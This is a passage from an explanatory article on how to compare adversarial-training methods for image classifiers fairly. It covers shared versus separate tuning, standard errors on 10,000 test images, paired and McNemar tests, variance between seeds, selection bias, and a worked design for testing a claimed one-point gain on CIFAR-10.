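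Such a table can also fail to show that a method collapsed. Plain FGSM training reached 37.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, although its robust accuracy dropped to zero in every run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion at ε = 8/255. The validation step probably picked a checkpoint from before the collapse. An early checkpoint would also explain the network's clean accuracy of 69.2%, the lowest of all the methods.

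### The same methods on the leaderboard and after retraining

Four of the retrained methods also have an entry by their inventors on RobustBench:

| Method | Leaderboard network | Leaderboard | Retrained by Pan and Yao on ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | 44.0% | 44.3% (50.5% with weight averaging) |
| FGSM with a gradient-alignment penalty | 18-layer ResNet | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 18-layer ResNet | 43.2% | 43.1% |
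| "Free" adversarial training | WRN-34-10 | 41.5% | 44.3% |

The gradient-alignment penalty of Andriushchenko and Flammarion leads the random start by 0.7 points on the leaderboard and by 4.9 after retraining. A shared recipe can therefore increase a difference as well as reduce it, but the random start varied by 5.3 points between seeds, so the size of the new lead is uncertain. "Free" training trails the random start on the leaderboard, despite its much larger network, but is slightly ahead after retraining.

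Across the whole CIFAR-10 comparison, a few methods are clearly worse than the rest, which score close together. Twelve of the 18 single-step methods scored between 47.4% and 50.1%, and the best six were within 0.7 points of each other. Plain FGSM training, which does not prevent collapse, scored ten points below the lowest of those twelve, so preventing collapse matters much more than which method is used to prevent it.

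Pan and Yao have a stake in the result because they and their colleagues invented LIET and three of the other methods. All four are among the six best single-step methods on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao know how to tune these methods and may know less about tuning some of the rivals. However, their tables show PGD-AT with weight averaging ahead of all four on both CIFAR datasets, which would be unexpected if they had arranged the comparison to favour their own methods.

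The comparison includes neither TRADES nor ATDA, and it covers only 18-layer networks. ATDA would fit its scope because it is a single-step method, and the benchmark already has code for testing such methods. Adding TRADES with weight averaging would show whether its lead of one or two points over PGD-AT persists on a small network. A search of online preprints found no 2025 or 2026 benchmark that retrains TRADES and its rivals in this way.

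## What comparison would show that a gain is real?

When Pan and Yao trained every method with the same recipe, NuAT came first among the single-step methods on CIFAR-10 and last on the two harder datasets. NuAT may be weaker on those datasets, or the recipe may not suit it there. A convincing comparison has to distinguish between these explanations and show that the gap between methods is larger than chance would produce.

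### One recipe for all, or one for each?

A shared recipe removes the confounder behind the reversals between TRADES and PGD-AT, and it stops researchers from tuning their own method more than its rivals. Pan and Yao argue that the extras in their recipe, weight averaging and label smoothing, favour no method because every method gets them. That is true only if the extras help every method equally, and the effect of a training setting often depends on what is being tested. When Pang and colleagues compared eight activation functions, four did much worse at the usual weight decay of 0.0005, so they trained those four at 0.00005 instead. A benchmark that held weight decay at 0.0005 would have ranked the functions partly by how well they work at that value.

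Tuning each method separately avoids this problem, which is why Pang and colleagues wanted older defences retrained with better settings. But it favours the method that is tuned more. Choosing among three common weight decays was enough to raise PGD-AT's score by up to 5.8 points.

Some comparisons are uneven even though the methods appear to share a training setup. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a new penalty to PGD-AT and to TRADES, and uses validation images to set the penalty's weight. The rival methods use the new method's learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but otherwise keep the settings from their original papers. The penalty's weight is therefore tuned for this training setup, while TRADES uses a β chosen for a different one.

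*SORA*, which adapts the step size in single-step training, also argues against heavy tuning of any kind. Fast methods exist to save computation, it argues, so a method that needs a long search on each new dataset loses its main advantage. It therefore uses one configuration on every dataset and network, and gives each competing method the single best configuration from earlier work. This is a fair test of convenience, but it could still understate how well the competing methods can perform.

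The usual compromise is to give each method the same number of trial runs and the same ranges for the settings they share. The researcher then picks each method's best run using validation images that are kept out of the final test. The baseline also needs an extra setting to tune, as a counterpart to the new method's penalty weight. For PGD-AT, the obvious choice is the perturbation limit used in training, since raising it slightly brought PGD-AT almost level with TRADES.

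Even when two methods get the same search budget, one can score higher by chance. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated three kinds of automatic search 20 times each, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, the results varied about as much between searches as between different initial weights.

### Sampling error on 10,000 images

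Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the relevant statistics for tests of language models, but the formulas fit any test that marks each item right or wrong. If a network classifies a share p of n images correctly under attack, the standard error of that share is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. This is the typical distance between the measured score and the true score, meaning the one the network would get on an unlimited supply of similar images under the same attack. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured score contains the true score about 95% of the time. The interval does not account for adversarial examples that the attack missed. Bouthillier and colleagues compared this formula with the variation from redrawing the data in three classification tasks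 and found that the two matched well.

For two independent measurements, the errors combine as √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.7 points. But researchers normally test both networks on the same images, many of which are easy for both or hopeless for both. Only the images on which the networks disagree contribute to the gap. If they disagree on a share d of the images and the gap is Δ, Miller's paired formula becomes

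$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

With disagreement on 10% of the images, this is about 0.3 points. The table applies both calculations to three gaps, assuming 1,000 disagreements in each case.

| Gap | Only A correct | Only B correct | Gap in standard errors, unpaired | Gap in standard errors, paired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 510 images | 490 images | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 |
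| 1 point | 550 images | 450 images | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 5 points | 750 images | 250 images | 7.1 | 16 | 4.4 to 5.6 |

A gap of 0.2 points, such as the one between early-stopped PGD-AT and the published TRADES score, could easily be sampling error, but a gap of five points could not. Judging a one-point gap requires comparing the two networks image by image, because the answer depends on how often they disagree. At 20% disagreement, the paired standard error rises to 0.45 points, and a one-point gap only just clears the 95% threshold. Readers can't work out the disagreement rate from two published accuracies, so authors would need to release the result for every image.

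With those results, an exact McNemar test can replace the formula. It takes only the images on which the networks disagree and calculates the probability that fair coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is about 55% for a split of 510 to 490 and about 0.2% for 550 to 450.

*ARMOR++* (2026), a study of attacks on deepfake detectors, uses this test for 12 comparisons and applies a Holm–Bonferroni correction. For any difference to count as significant, the smallest of the 12 p-values must be below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. Without a correction, 12 independent comparisons between equally good methods would produce at least one "significant" difference 46% of the time.

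### Adding the variation between training runs

A paired test of two networks can show that one network is better than the other. A claim about a training method also has to hold for other random seeds. With k runs per method, a cautious way to combine the two kinds of error is

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{k}$$

where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations between runs. To get the paired term, average each image's result over a method's runs before comparing the methods. Five runs on 10,000 images do not amount to a test on 50,000, because the images are the same each time. The sum is cautious because part of the spread between runs is image-by-image disagreement that the paired term already counts.

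If the paired term is 0.32 and each standard deviation is 0.2, as in Gowal and colleagues' ten runs of PGD-AT, the combined error is 0.42 points with one run per method, 0.36 with three and 0.34 with five. More runs barely help because they do not reduce the error from having only 10,000 images. A paper that reports only the spread between seeds may therefore omit most of the uncertainty. Across five tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing the initial weights generally produced less than half as much variance as redrawing the data, and that the total variance was about as large as typical published improvements.

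Certified robustness can vary far more between seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no change to an image within ε alters the network's answer. Clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. They compared this spread with the gains reported in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval.

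The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Le and Cao trained with ordinary cross-entropy, not with a method designed to make proofs easier, and they quote the spread at the ε where it was largest. Near that ε, the average share of inputs with a proof fell from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, so small differences between networks could produce very different scores. Networks trained for certification may vary much less. It is still fair to criticise the missing confidence intervals, because without them readers can't tell how much those networks vary.

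### Why three seeds can miss a collapse

A standard deviation from three runs describes ordinary variation reasonably well, but it can miss rare failures. If one run in ten collapses on average, a set of three runs will include no collapses 73% of the time, and a set of ten will include none 35% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse requires 29 runs. When no collapses are seen, three runs rule out only collapse rates above 63% with 95% confidence, and ten runs rule out only rates above 26%.

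*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* ran each training setting ten times on CIFAR-100 and counted a run as masked if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under PGD-10 than under Square. With β = 6 and a batch size of 128, both from the original TRADES recipe, one run in ten was masked. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, seven in ten were. Three seeds per setting would probably have revealed the masking in the second setting but missed it in the first.

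When some runs fail, a mean with a standard deviation is a poor summary. In the FastAT Benchmark, ELLE scored 32.5% ± 25.3, so a range of two standard deviations would extend down to −18%, which is impossible. Under a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should avoid error bars that include impossible values. They should also state which sources of variation the error bars cover and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. With three or even ten runs, the simplest solution is to print every score.

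Authors can decline to follow such advice. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) answers "No" to the same checklist item, explaining that it ran every experiment ten times and reports the mean, so the data for error bars evidently existed. There is even less guidance specific to adversarial robustness. *Auto-ART* ranks five research gaps, including attacks of several types and defences with random components, but none of them concerns how to compare two training methods statistically.

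### How picking the best creates a gain

Suppose a new method is exactly as good as PGD-AT. A researcher trains it with 20 equally good settings, tests all 20 networks on the same 1,000 images, and reports the highest score next to a single run of PGD-AT. If, for any two networks, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of one point, which corresponds to 0.7 points for each score. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above their mean, so the new method will appear to lead by 1.3 points on average, and by more than one point in about two out of three repetitions.

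| Networks tried | Average false gain, 1,000 test images | Average false gain, 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |
| 5 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 100 | 1.8 points | 0.6 points |

Choosing among checkpoints of one run has the same effect, but weaker, because networks from neighbouring epochs make similar mistakes. If the researcher uses validation images to choose a network and then tests only that network, the average false gain in this example is zero.

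Le and Cao object to picking the best seed for proofs of robustness, even though a proof applies to one particular network, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune after the test. Picking the best is reasonable for someone who wants to deploy that network, but its result is weak evidence about the method that produced it. The best seed's advantage may not carry over to new images either. Le and Cao cite work by Jordan on ordinary accuracy, in which seeds that did better on one test set did no better on average on a second.

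Selecting runs by their accuracy under PGD can do more harm. In one pair of TRADES runs that differed only in their seed, the masked run scored 28.7% under PGD-10 and the normal one 24.4%. Under AutoAttack, the masked run scored 10.4% and the normal one 20.3%, so selecting by PGD-10 accuracy would have kept the less robust run.

### A test of a claimed one-point gain

Suppose a paper claims that a new loss adds one point of robust accuracy to PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) lists a falsifiable hypothesis as its first minimum requirement, followed by several seeds and effect sizes with 95% intervals. Here the hypothesis is that the new loss beats PGD-AT by one point under the strongest attacks available when both are tuned equally and held to the same minimum clean accuracy.

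The main comparison uses ResNet-18 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The researchers also train and test at 4/255 and 12/255, because ATDA's lead at a small limit did not predict its result at a larger one. They use a wide network at 8/255 to check whether the gain depends on network size.

They set aside 5,000 training images for validation, which gives an error of 0.45 points when two settings are compared on the same images. With only 1,000, the error would be one point, too large to choose between good settings.

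Each method gets 20 trial runs at each limit. Both searches cover the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. The search for the new loss also covers its penalty weight, and the search for PGD-AT also covers the training limit. Both methods use weight averaging. The researchers keep the checkpoint that classifies the most validation images correctly under both PGD-10 and an attack on the differences between logits. They use the same score to choose among the settings that meet the minimum clean accuracy.

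The researchers then do ten new training runs for each method at its best setting, varying the initial weights, the order of the images and the random cropping and flipping. Ideally, they would repeat the whole search for the best setting for every run, but that would take 20 times as much computation. Bouthillier and colleagues found that tuning once and varying everything else used about a fiftieth of the computation the ideal required, and came closer to it than varying only one source of randomness.

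The comparison can also test the procedure itself by training each method with the other's recipe. If the new loss does better under both recipes, the choice between shared and separate tuning no longer matters. If it does better only under its own, the paper has to state the recipe as part of its claim.

The second addition is a null test, in which the researchers tune and train PGD-AT a second time from scratch and compare the two versions. A large gap between them would mean that the procedure is noisier than the formulas suggest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the idea of a null test, along with limits fixed before the results are known, from earlier work by Kaplan.

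Evaluators run AutoAttack and an attack designed for the new loss against the final networks on all 10,000 test images, then combine the results image by image. They check for masking, using methods such as rescaled logits and planted adversarial examples, before anyone looks at the test scores.

With ten runs per method and 10% disagreement, the combined standard error is about 0.33 points, so the 95% interval extends 0.64 points either way. The researchers can therefore write down in advance what each result on ResNet-18 at 8/255 will mean:

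| Observed average gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 0.64 points | PGD-AT is behind, and the gain is real under these attacks |
| 0.36 to 0.64 points | Inconclusive, since the interval contains both zero and one |
| Below 0.36 points | The interval excludes a gain of one point, so the claim fails |

The first result has a probability of about 86% if the true gain is one point, and the third has the same probability if there is no gain. One point is therefore close to the smallest claimed gain that the CIFAR-10 test set can confirm or rule out. Testing a claim of 0.3 points would require many more test images, or networks that disagree on far fewer of them.

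The claim would also be weaker if the lead disappeared under the attack designed for the new loss, or reversed on the wide network. One collapse in ten runs would not refute an average gain, but the authors would have to report it next to the mean. If the new loss did worse at 12/255, the claim would be limited to smaller perturbations.

| Part of the test | Training runs |
|---|---|
| Tuning on ResNet-18: 2 methods, 3 limits, 20 settings | 120 |
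| Final runs on ResNet-18: 2 methods, 3 limits, 10 seeds | 60 |
| Wide network at 8/255: 2 methods, 10 settings and 5 seeds each | 30 |
| Swapped recipes on ResNet-18 at 8/255: 2 methods, 5 seeds | 10 |
| Null test on ResNet-18 at 8/255: 20 settings and 10 seeds | 30 |
| Total | 250 |

In Pan and Yao's benchmark, one run of PGD-AT with weight averaging on ResNet-18 took 7,027 seconds, just under two hours. If training with the new loss takes the same time and the wide network takes ten times as long, the full set of runs would need about 1,000 GPU-hours, or a little over five days on eight GPUs. The 30 wide-network runs would account for more than half of that time. A laboratory with one GPU could run the main comparison alone, which has 60 training runs, in about five days. That would show whether the gain exists on a small network at a limit of 8/255, but not whether it holds on larger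 networks or at other limits.
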